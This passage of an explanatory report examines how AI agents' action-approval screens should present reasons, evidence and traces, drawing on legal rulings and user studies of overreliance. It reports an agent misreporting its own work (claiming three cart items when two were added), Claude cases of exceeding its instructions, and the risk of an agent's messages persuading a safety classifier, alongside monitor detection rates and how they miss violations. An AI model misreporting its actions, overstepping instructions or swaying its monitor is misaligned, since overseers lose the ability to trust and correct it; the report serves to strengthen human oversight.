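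The argument works better for routine actions with one factor that passed the but-for test and no listed counterevidence. An approver who reviews a €40 order for printer paper misses little if she sees only that it is within budget.

### The argument for the complete trace

The opposing argument starts from distrust of whoever does the shortening.

1. *Every short version leaves something out, and its author chooses what.* This is correct, and the author can be a person, a template or another model.
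2. *Nobody can know in advance which omitted fact will matter.* Nobody can know all of them, but many are predictable. Payment fraud often involves a changed account, so a company can require every request to mention one.
3. *The complete trace leaves nothing out.* It leaves out options the agent never considered and the computation inside the model. More importantly, an approver who can't read all of it will skim, and her skimming is also a selection. It leaves no record, whereas an investigator can later examine a rule that software used to select facts.
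4. *The approver should therefore read the complete trace.* The earlier steps support giving her access to it, so that she can check anything in the short version. They don't show that she should start there. In the auditor case, a log contains every necessary fact and still leaves her to find the connection.

The first step is the hardest to answer, because a short explanation gives the approver something new to trust. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own screen, warning that a confident but wrong statement could cause the overreliance it is meant to prevent. In their test, the monitoring software that supplies these statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The screen doesn't show missed violations, so the approver gets no warning to look further.

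The software found 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps when it had complete records, but only 51 when it had partial ones. Hossain and colleagues therefore keep "unknown" separate from "allowed" and want the screen to show when evidence is missing. They have not yet tested whether people notice a deliberately wrong statement.

Each extra stage of shortening can also pass on an earlier mistake. Vineis and colleagues had a model fill in the structured report from a single prompt, then turned that report into a short text. The model filled in the report very badly. People judged 90% of the short texts faithful to the report, but only 48% reasonably complete as accounts of the run, compared with 94% when the report came from the full method. Checking one summary against another can therefore miss an error they share, so the links in an approval request should lead to the original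 log.

### What European courts require

Lawmakers and judges have faced a similar choice for people affected by automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information contradicted the facts.

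The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice held that this requires a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described, the company had to explain the real one.

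The judgment does not prescribe a format. The Austrian court may find it sufficient for the company to tell the woman how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is close to the but-for test. By the same reasoning, sending someone the complete trace of an agent's run would probably not explain the decision to them. Giving them a single factor that sounds plausible but played no part in the decision would not explain it either.

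The Court also addressed how to check a short explanation. An expert in the Austrian case had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave each of the woman's details, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. If a company believes such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The person can therefore get a short explanation while the authority or court examines the evidence behind it.

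### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act's *Article 86* creates a separate right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, except critical infrastructure. A person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

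Article 86 does not define "main elements". *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. The Court of Justice reads the GDPR the same way. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 can also apply when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output, so it is more relevant to companies with human approvers.

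Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed many of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*), and the list of amendments in *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not mention it.

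The original date therefore appears to stand. But the right in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right before December 2027.

### Why an approver needs something else

Neither right is likely to cover the €48,000 invoice if the supplier is a company, because the GDPR protects individuals and Annex III does not list invoice payments. Even where these rights apply, they are a poor model for approval requests because they help people challenge decisions already made against them.

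A truthful short explanation of a refusal gives the factors that counted against the person, because those settled the decision. The principal reasons in US credit law are meant to do this. An approval request usually proposes an action, so the factors that settled the agent's decision are the ones in favour of acting. A truthful short explanation of the request therefore leaves out the reasons to refuse it, and the company has to add them separately.

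The two readers also lack different information. The woman in the Austrian case knew her own address and payment history but not how Dun & Bradstreet had used such data. An approver in an accounts department probably knows the company's payment rules but hasn't opened this supplier's file, so she needs the facts and links to the records.

A refused customer can also dispute the decision later, and the company may reverse it, but the approver has to notice the changed account before the money leaves. "Without the order match, the agent would have held this invoice" might be a good explanation for someone contesting a decision, but an approver who read only that could still send €48,000 to a thief.

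## What approvers do with short reasons and full traces

Researchers can test whether an approver who reads a short reason would overlook a changed bank account, and earlier experiments give some cause for concern. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were correct, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). Hossain and colleagues draw on that study and a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues to conclude that explanations can increase overreliance, in which people accept proposals they should have refused, unless the explanations make the proposals easier to check.

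Those studies concerned advice. An approver decides whether an agent may act, and Hossain and colleagues ran an experiment on that decision.

### Four screens for the same requests

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Each person approved or denied 12 requests from an agent that handled email, cloud documents or purchasing and whose runs lasted up to 12 steps. Six of the requests were legitimate and six would have broken a restriction the user had set.

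The conventional prompt showed only a short description of the action. Another screen added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log added the user's restriction and every recorded event in order. The Cumulative Consent Ledger, the screen from the auditor case, organised the same facts as the log around the combined consequence of approving. Neither the log nor the Ledger included a verdict on whether the action was allowed.

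| Screen | Forbidden requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People approved 37 fewer forbidden requests with the Ledger than with the conventional prompt. The log alone accounts for 27 of the 37, so most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts.

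Only the comparison between the log and the Ledger tests how the facts should be organised. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of forbidden approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the Ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The Ledger is probably better, but the data are compatible with no benefit. The study had 120 forbidden requests per screen, and it would have needed more than 450 to detect a difference of this size four times out of five, even if every decision were independent.

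The evidence on speed is slightly stronger. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log, though the interval, from 0.1 to 11 seconds, just excludes zero. They still took twice as long with the Ledger as with the conventional prompt, and reported a much higher workload.

The Ledger's advantage was largest in the 12-step runs, where people approved 13 of 60 forbidden requests with it and 20 of 60 with the log. The advantage disappeared when the violation depended on a chain of several files. These groups are small and overlap.

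### The cost of refusing more

An approver who refuses everything avoids every forbidden action, so approvals of legitimate requests matter too. They fell from 110 with the conventional prompt to 103 with the Ledger. The adjusted difference between the log and the Ledger was only 1.7 points, but the interval runs from 10.9 points fewer approvals to 7.5 more, so Hossain and colleagues do not claim that the Ledger leaves legitimate work unharmed.

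The fall matters more in a company, where forbidden requests are much rarer than in the experiment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are forbidden and approvers behave as the volunteers did.

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved, of 10 | Legitimate requests refused, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 5.5 | 83 |
| Chronological log | 3.3 | 124 |
| Ledger | 2.4 | 140 |

Replacing the conventional prompt with the Ledger would prevent about three forbidden actions but cause 58 more needless refusals. That is worthwhile if one forbidden action does more harm than about 19 needless refusals, which is easily true of a €48,000 payment to a thief but not of a badly named file in a shared folder.

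Approvers would probably behave differently from the volunteers. Someone who approves hundreds of sound requests in a row gets into the habit of approving, and Hossain and colleagues expect this habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. A session of 12 requests, half of them forbidden, can't measure that effect.

### Testing the monitor without people

The user study assumed that the Ledger's statements were correct. In practice, monitoring software has to work out the consequence of each action, so Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately.

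The experiment used two small open models as agents and 24 pairs of scenarios, each pair consisting of a malicious and a harmless version. Each agent ran every version five times, for a total of 120 malicious and 120 harmless runs per agent. No person took part, and software made the approval decisions. In one setting it approved everything, and in the other it blocked any action that the monitor flagged or could not judge.

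| | Forbidden effects, approving everything | Forbidden effects, with blocking | Harmless runs completed, approving everything | Harmless runs completed, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 6 | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58 | 7 | 110 | 106 |

The researchers also tested the monitor with parts removed. The full monitor detected 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. It detected 48 without links between files and their sources, and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. When it could not compare actions with the user's own restriction, it detected 30, and its false alarms on harmless requests rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. A general warning about sensitive actions is therefore a poor substitute for the rule the user set.

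Nobody has yet tested people and the monitor together, but a rough calculation suggests that a fairly small number of misses by the monitor could cancel the Ledger's whole advantage over the plain log. If approvers let through 24.2% of the 107 violations the monitor caught, the rate in the user study, and all of the 13 it missed or could not judge, they would approve about 39 of the 120, the same number as with the log. Assuming they would approve all 13 is pessimistic, because the Ledger should at least show that evidence is missing in the six cases the monitor could not judge.

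### When only the approver knows

In all these scenarios, the record contained the fact that exposed the violation. An approver may also know something the agent has no access to. For example, the supplier's bookkeeper might have told the approver on the phone yesterday that the company still uses its old bank.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied this situation with 752 people acting as hiring managers. Participants saw ten past hiring decisions, then judged new candidates with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula that determined the right answer. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating.

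For every candidate, people made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned money for each correct one. A third saw no reasoning, only a message that the AI was thinking. Another third read a brief version with one line of argument, and the rest read an extensive version with three that all led to the same recommendation.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI, same information | Agreed with the AI, when they knew more | Accuracy gained from knowing more |
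|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People in every group used information the AI didn't have, and it helped them considerably. But those who read the AI's reasoning overruled it less often and gained less, even though they knew exactly what it was missing. Their gain was about a sixth smaller with the extensive version of the reasoning and about a ninth smaller with the brief one.

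Agreement did not differ detectably between the two lengths, so shortening the reasoning did not solve the problem. But the short version was the first third of the full argument, and it also supported the recommendation. The result therefore does not show what would happen if a short explanation contained a reason to refuse.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation did not prevent the effect. When people and the AI had the same information, relying on the AI more made people slightly more accurate, because the AI was the better judge. The task was artificial, with a known formula and only three ratings, and the participants weren't professional recruiters. Chen and colleagues think experts could be more resistant because they trust their own knowledge, or less resistant if the reasoning uses the jargon of their field.

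### Knowing the factors but missing the mistake

A larger experiment by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, comes closest to testing whether people should see only the factors that settled a decision. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge five algorithm-assisted credit decisions and to accept or challenge each one. Two decisions were correct, and three were mistaken refusals. The algorithm had used incorrect data in one refusal, relied on a single factor in another, and ignored relevant facts in the third, including the applicant's income of £280,000.

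Everyone saw the applicant's full profile and one of four explanations. A data list described all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used. A factor list showed only the factors the algorithm had used, how important each one was, and whether it helped or hurt. A combined version added averages and data sources to the factor list, and the longest version also stated the algorithm's exact rule.

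| Explanation | Correct judgements, average of all five decisions | Incorrect data | Relied on one factor | Ignored relevant facts | Felt confident to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data list | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Factor list | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combined | 78% | 95% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combined, with rule | 75% | 93% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

The factor list helped slightly with incorrect data, perhaps because there were fewer entries to compare. It did harm with the other two mistakes, and the exact rule did more harm. People who saw the exact rule challenged the refusal of the applicant with the £280,000 income only 31% of the time, compared with 51% for people who saw the data list.

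They had not misunderstood the explanation. When asked which factor mattered most to the algorithm, 67% of people with the data list answered correctly, compared with 83% to 85% of the others. The others knew more about what had driven the decision, but they were worse at noticing that it was wrong, and more of them felt confident.

The payment case is similar because the agent gave the changed bank details no weight. Everyone in the FCA experiment could see the income in the profile, but many still accepted the refusal. Showing the bank change on the screen may therefore not be enough if the explanation beside it covers only the order match.

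Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it, but not whether the logic was sensible. The experiment was not designed to test this. It also had no group without an explanation, so we know only that the data list did better than the other three explanations. The researchers used their own simplified algorithm to decide which refusals were mistaken, and a real lender might have defended some of them. With two possible answers, 51% is no better than guessing, so even the best explanation did not help people notice that the algorithm had ignored something relevant.

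### Looking for errors in a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft of people who had to read the trace of an agent's work. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, people used the web agent Magentic-UI with its ordinary trace. Together, they and the agent got the wrong result in 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium price comparison and 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated the missing youth price. Three people noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. In a simpler task, one participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed that it had added two. A full trace can therefore contain both a false statement by the agent and the evidence against it.

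The second study compared three summaries, with the full trace always available. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text cited screenshots, and a checklist covered the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the checklist. The flowchart showed little except the agent's process, which many people found reasonable even when the answer was wrong. But the study tested each summary on different tasks and collected only about two dozen judgments of wrong answers for each, so the ranking is tentative. People also took longest with the checklist, almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others.

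In the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace and linked each requirement to the text and screenshots behind it. Each participant judged four finished tasks with this version and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New screen | Effect in standard deviations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
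| Time when they found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the new screen did not help them find more errors. Its small lead came entirely from correct answers, two of which people rejected when they used the ordinary trace. The new screen probably helped people find errors faster, though the interval is also consistent with no effect.

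The increase in confidence when people missed an error is the most worrying result, and the only one whose interval excludes zero. The researchers had prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported in the trace that it had met a requirement, that requirement got a green tick on the checklist. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The Ledger shows facts from an independent recorder and leaves the judgement to the reader, which may be why confidence matched accuracy better with the Ledger than with the log.

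Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced any difference between the screens. Few approvers would do that much work for a routine request.

### Full traces, summaries and two-sided reasons

Palod and colleagues compared a model's full written reasoning with shorter explanations of the same answers. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates science and maths problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges, chosen to be too hard for them to solve. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The acceptance rates for wrong answers in this table are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

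| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Reasons for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Reasons for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning and one-sided reasons persuade people without informing them. The figures give some support to this for one-sided reasons, since acceptance rose for wrong answers as well as right ones. The conclusion seems too strong for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. People who saw full reasoning were also as accurate as those who saw reasons for and against.

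People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when a mistake has serious consequences. But with about 96 judgments of wrong answers per group, each percentage is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. People who knew something about a problem benefited most from the reasoning or its summary, while those who did not expect to solve it did best with arguments on both sides.

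Length has a separate effect on confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

A short explanation can also be persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied the style of explanations while keeping their length roughly constant. They asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also read a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. With explanations, people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, so their accuracy did not measurably change.

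Planted mistakes test more directly whether people read an explanation critically. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted flaws into a model's reasoning and asked people to judge it. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion trusted it more and noticed fewer of the flaws. Agreement may have made them less careful, or missing the flaws may have led them to agree, and the correlation does not show which. Either way, an approver who already expects to pay an invoice is unlikely to be the best judge of an argument for paying it.

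### What people say they prefer

The explanation that approvers say is most useful may not be the one that helps them most. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) explained the rules of a simulated self-driving car to 231 people. Each person received the same rules in one of four formats: a decision tree, plain text, simplified text or program code. Participants predicted what the car would do in four situations, before and after reading the explanation.

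People with the decision tree predicted about 1.3 more of the four situations correctly than people with the simplified text, after adjusting for their earlier performance. Yet people rated the simplified text as more useful. Predicting what a car will do is different from approving a payment, where the approver already knows what the agent proposes. Still, the result is a reason not to choose an approval screen by asking people which one they find more useful.

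Winikoff's comparison of full and contrastive explanations relied entirely on such ratings. Winikoff also asked whether each system had done what it should. For two of the six decisions, people who read the full explanation were less convinced that it had than people who had no explanation. The systems were trustworthy, so this extra doubt was unwarranted. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can lower people's confidence for no good reason. The study contained no mistakes to find, so it can't show whether contrastive explanations would help an approver notice one.

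Understanding an agent and predicting what it will do may call for different explanations. In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) found that the explanations people considered useful differed between the two tasks.

### Why more information helped in one study and hurt in others

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people made better decisions when they saw more of the record. In the FCA experiment, more detail about the algorithm's logic led to worse decisions. The difference may depend on what people were judging and who had the fact that would have exposed a mistake.

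| Study | What people judged | Where the revealing fact was | How they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Whether an agent may act | In the log and the Ledger, but not the conventional prompt | Compare the effect with the user's restriction |
| Chen and colleagues | An AI's recommendation | In a rating only they could see | Weigh that rating themselves |
| Belton and colleagues | A credit decision already made | In the applicant's profile | Compare the data, or use their own judgement |
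| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | An agent's finished answer | In screenshots or on websites | Open the pages or redo the task |
| Palod and colleagues | An answer to an exam problem | In knowledge they mostly lacked | Look for weak points in the argument |

The studies also differed in the kind of material they added. The log in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues contained facts about what the agent had done and what the user had forbidden. In the studies by Chen and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, most of the extra text consisted of arguments for the AI's answer. A "complete trace" can contain both. The Hossain experiment is good evidence for giving approvers the record of events, but not for adding the agent's reasoning.

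Facts helped most when people had a clear standard to compare them with, such as the "summary totals only" rule in the auditor case. People in the FCA experiment had no rule for how much an income of £280,000 should count, but they did well on incorrect data, where they only had to compare two entries.

Written explanations sometimes help. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four kinds of support on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for US law schools. People who read the AI's explanation accepted 89.2% of its correct answers and overcame 47.5% of its wrong ones, the highest rates for any kind of support. They were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. This may be because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. Even so, more than half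 of the AI's wrong answers misled them.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) tested a similar case in fact-checking, using explanations that extracted the relevant evidence and showed how it supported the AI's verdict. People did not rely on incorrect advice more with these explanations than with none, whereas high-level summaries had misled people in earlier studies. Quoting evidence makes an explanation easier to check, but the quotation can be selective. An agent could accurately quote the matching order and the supplier's clean history but leave out the new account number.

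None of these experiments tested a single decisive factor confirmed by reruns. The closest things tested were the FCA's factor list, the brief reasoning in the hiring study and the one-sided reasons for exam answers. All three made people more likely to accept at least some decisions they should have rejected. But none of them came with a warning about facts against the decision, and Palod and colleagues found that people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against an answer. Approvers might therefore do well with a sentence about the order match followed by one about the changed account, but that combination still needs to be tested.

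## Designing and testing the approval screen

Before designing an approval screen, a company should decide which requests reach a person, because even a good screen achieves little if it is the sixtieth an approver has seen that morning.

### Which requests deserve a person's time

The best public figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, it originally asked by default before any action that modified code or systems. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*) and, by August 2026, 97% (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). Yet users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of them probably just wanted a different approach, but the gap suggests that people pay more attention to one large decision than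 to many small ones.

Many users avoid the prompts. About 62% had either switched off all permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions, citing Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined millions of interactions.

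Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. For this reason, Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only 6 that the classifier missed.

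Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't protecting their own files, so real developers might be more careful. Fast clickers may also have reached 50 prompts more often than careful readers, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, 13.6% is far too low for a company to rely on approvers who see dozens of prompts in a session.

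A rough formula shows which requests are worth a person's time:

value of review = p × L × d − c

where p is the chance that the request is bad, L is the loss if it goes through, d is the chance that the approver catches it, and c is the cost of her time. Suppose 1% of payments to recently changed accounts are fraudulent. For the €48,000 invoice, a review is worth €82 before costs if she catches 17% of bad requests, but only €24 if she catches 5%. For a €40 order of printer paper with a 0.1% chance of being bad, it is worth less than a cent. Coding prompts are a poor guide to the real value of d for payments, but the comparison shows that trivial requests can cost more than the time it takes to read them. If fifty paper orders wear the approver down, they also make her less likely to stop the fraudulent invoice.

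Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions into three tiers. It allows read-only tools and anything the user has specifically permitted. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review those later. Everything else goes to the classifier, and a person takes over after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Cloudflare lists payments, deletions and external communications as operations that need oversight. The accounts agent's actions could be divided in a similar way, as follows.

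| Request | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Look up an order or a supplier | Nobody, since the agent changes nothing |
| Fill in a payment form without sending it | Nobody, since a clerk can delete the form |
| Make a payment that company policy forbids | A fixed rule blocks it |
| Make a small payment to an account the company has used before | Software, with a person checking a sample later |
| Make a large payment, pay a changed account or delete records | A person |
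| Take an action that the software cannot assess | A person, who sees what evidence is missing |

The last row follows a suggestion by Hossain and colleagues. When their monitor had only partial records and blocked everything it could not assess, the share of harmless runs that finished fell to 76.7%. Asking a person about the unclear cases instead of blocking them would let more legitimate work finish.

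Software will also miss some dangerous actions. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where Claude had exceeded its instructions, Anthropic's classifier let 17% through. In these misses, it usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

### What to put on the screen

Hossain and colleagues designed their screen around four principles: restate the user's intent, show the exact action, combine the consequences into one statement, and make every claim checkable. The payment case calls for a fifth, which is to show the evidence against the action even if the agent ignored it. The approver then sees these items in order.

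1. *The user's original restriction, word for word.* If a model paraphrases "summary totals only" as "share the invoice summary", the approver may no longer notice that raw rows break the rule.
2. *The exact action.* The amount, account and recipient come from the call that the software will execute.
3. *One statement of the reason or the consequence.* A consequence is better when earlier steps have changed what the action does, as in the auditor case. A reason is useful when the effect is clear but the approver can't tell whether the action is justified.
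4. *The strongest evidence against the action.* Software selects it from the company's own list of warning signs. If it finds none, the line should read "None of the company's six checks found a problem", because "No evidence against" would claim too much.
5. *Links to the records.* Each link opens the trace at the relevant step. Another link opens the complete trace from the beginning.

The agent's own prose should stay out of the first view, except for one labelled reason. Anthropic removes Claude's messages from what the classifier reads so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. The classifier also did worse on the company's test of overreaching actions when it could read those messages and the results of tool calls. Although that test was of software, the earlier experiments on one-sided explanations give similar grounds for caution with people.

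### The payment request for three findings

The following requests are invented. In each, the finance manager's only restriction is that the agent must ask before paying more than €10,000. Engineers have rerun the decision 100 times under each condition. The first request covers a case with one decisive factor.

> **Pay €48,000 to this supplier?**
>
> Your instruction: "Process supplier invoices. Ask me before you pay more than €10,000."
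>
> Action: Pay €48,000 today to the account ending in 4471 (step 6).
>
> Reason, tested: The invoice matches the order (step 1). The agent proposed payment in 90 of 100 reruns, but in only 15 when the order was for €42,000.
>
> Against: The supplier's bank details changed last week (step 2). The log contains no confirmation of the change.
>
> Approve | Hold | Ask a question | Pass to a colleague | Open the complete trace

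The second is for a case where the agent needed several factors together.

> **Pay €48,000 to this supplier?**
>
> Your instruction: "Process supplier invoices. Ask me before you pay more than €10,000."
>
> Action: Pay €48,000 today to the account ending in 4471 (step 6).
>
> Reasons, tested: The agent needed all three of these facts: the invoice matches the order (step 1), the supplier has a clean history (step 2) and a discount expires today (step 4). It proposed payment in 90 of 100 reruns, but in no more than 21 when any one of them was different.
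>
> Against: The supplier's bank details changed last week, and its clean history covers only payments to the old account (step 2). The log contains no confirmation of the change.
>
> Approve | Hold | Ask a question | Pass to a colleague | Open the complete trace

The line of evidence against payment is longer here because the bank change also weakens one of the reasons for paying. An approver who learns this can see that the agent's case depends on a history that doesn't cover the new account.

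In the third case, the reruns have not identified a reason.

> **Pay €48,000 to this supplier?**
>
> Your instruction: "Process supplier invoices. Ask me before you pay more than €10,000."
>
> Action: Pay €48,000 today to the account ending in 4471 (step 6).
>
> Reason: Not identified. The agent says it proposes payment because the invoice matches the order (step 1), but tests do not support this. It proposed payment in 97 of 100 reruns, and in 94 with a mismatched order, a poor payment history and no discount.
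>
> Against: The supplier's bank details changed last week (step 2). The log contains no confirmation of the change.
>
> Approve | Hold | Ask a question | Pass to a colleague | Open the complete trace

This agent would have proposed payment for a bad invoice almost as often as for a good one, so the approver learns very little from its proposal. She should judge the invoice from the records alone, and the company should find out why the agent proposes payment so readily. If any two of the three facts would have been enough, the reruns do explain the decision, and the screen should describe those combinations.

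Companies won't rerun every decision. When they haven't rerun one, the line could read: "Reason given by the agent, not tested: The invoice matches the order. The log confirms the match." A hurried approver may take the confirmed match as proof that the match explains the decision, so the words "not tested" should come before the reason. The software should add "tested" only if it can link to a set of reruns for that request, and the agent should have no control over the label. A green tick would be a poor substitute because it doesn't show what was checked.

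### What the approval covers

An approval should apply only to the transaction on the screen. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky describes an employee who approves a machinery purchase. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet and changes the quantity and shipping address. Tsipursky argues that such a change should cancel the approval, and that the company should record which version the employee saw.

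Approval requests also need a time limit. Cloudflare's sample code waits up to seven days for an answer, with a reminder after four hours and escalation after a day. That is far too long for the €48,000 payment, because the discount expires tonight. By tomorrow, one of the three reasons in the second request would be false and the reruns would be out of date. If nobody has answered before the discount expires, the software should hold the invoice and prepare a new request.

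### When to let the approver ask questions

A short screen can't answer everything, and a spreadsheet experiment gives some idea of what happens when people can question an agent as it works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. Each time, it explains the step and shows the formula behind it, so the user can check one formula instead of hundreds of cells. The user can also ask a follow-up question, pick one that PISTA suggests, or change the step and compare the results.

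They first gave an early version without questions to eight people. Three wanted to ask the agent about its choices. All eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" because they were often unsure what to examine.

In the main study, 16 people each completed two spreadsheet tasks of up to 15 minutes, one with PISTA and one with a basic version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Afterwards, they explained what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted how many steps, mechanisms, formulas, errors and specific cells each explanation mentioned.

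| | PISTA | Basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Points mentioned in the explanation | 4.38 | 2.94 |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Share of the task completed correctly | 53% | 50% |

The difference in explanations is statistically significant (p = 0.015), though PISTA had an advantage because it displayed the formulas that people earned points for mentioning. People understood more of what the agent had done, but their results were hardly better. They also trusted PISTA more, and one participant said they therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. An approver who feels this way after a few good answers could miss the changed account.

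PISTA combined seven features, so the study can't show how much the questions contributed. At most about half of the participants used the suggested questions. Sabouri and colleagues didn't test approval of risky actions, and nearly all the participants were students or analysts who were comfortable with language models.

It seems best to let approvers ask questions when the action is high-stakes and the screen leaves something unresolved, such as an unidentified reason or a missing record. If approvers need to ask questions about a routine request, the screen probably needs improvement. The source of the answer should depend on the question.

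| The approver asks | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
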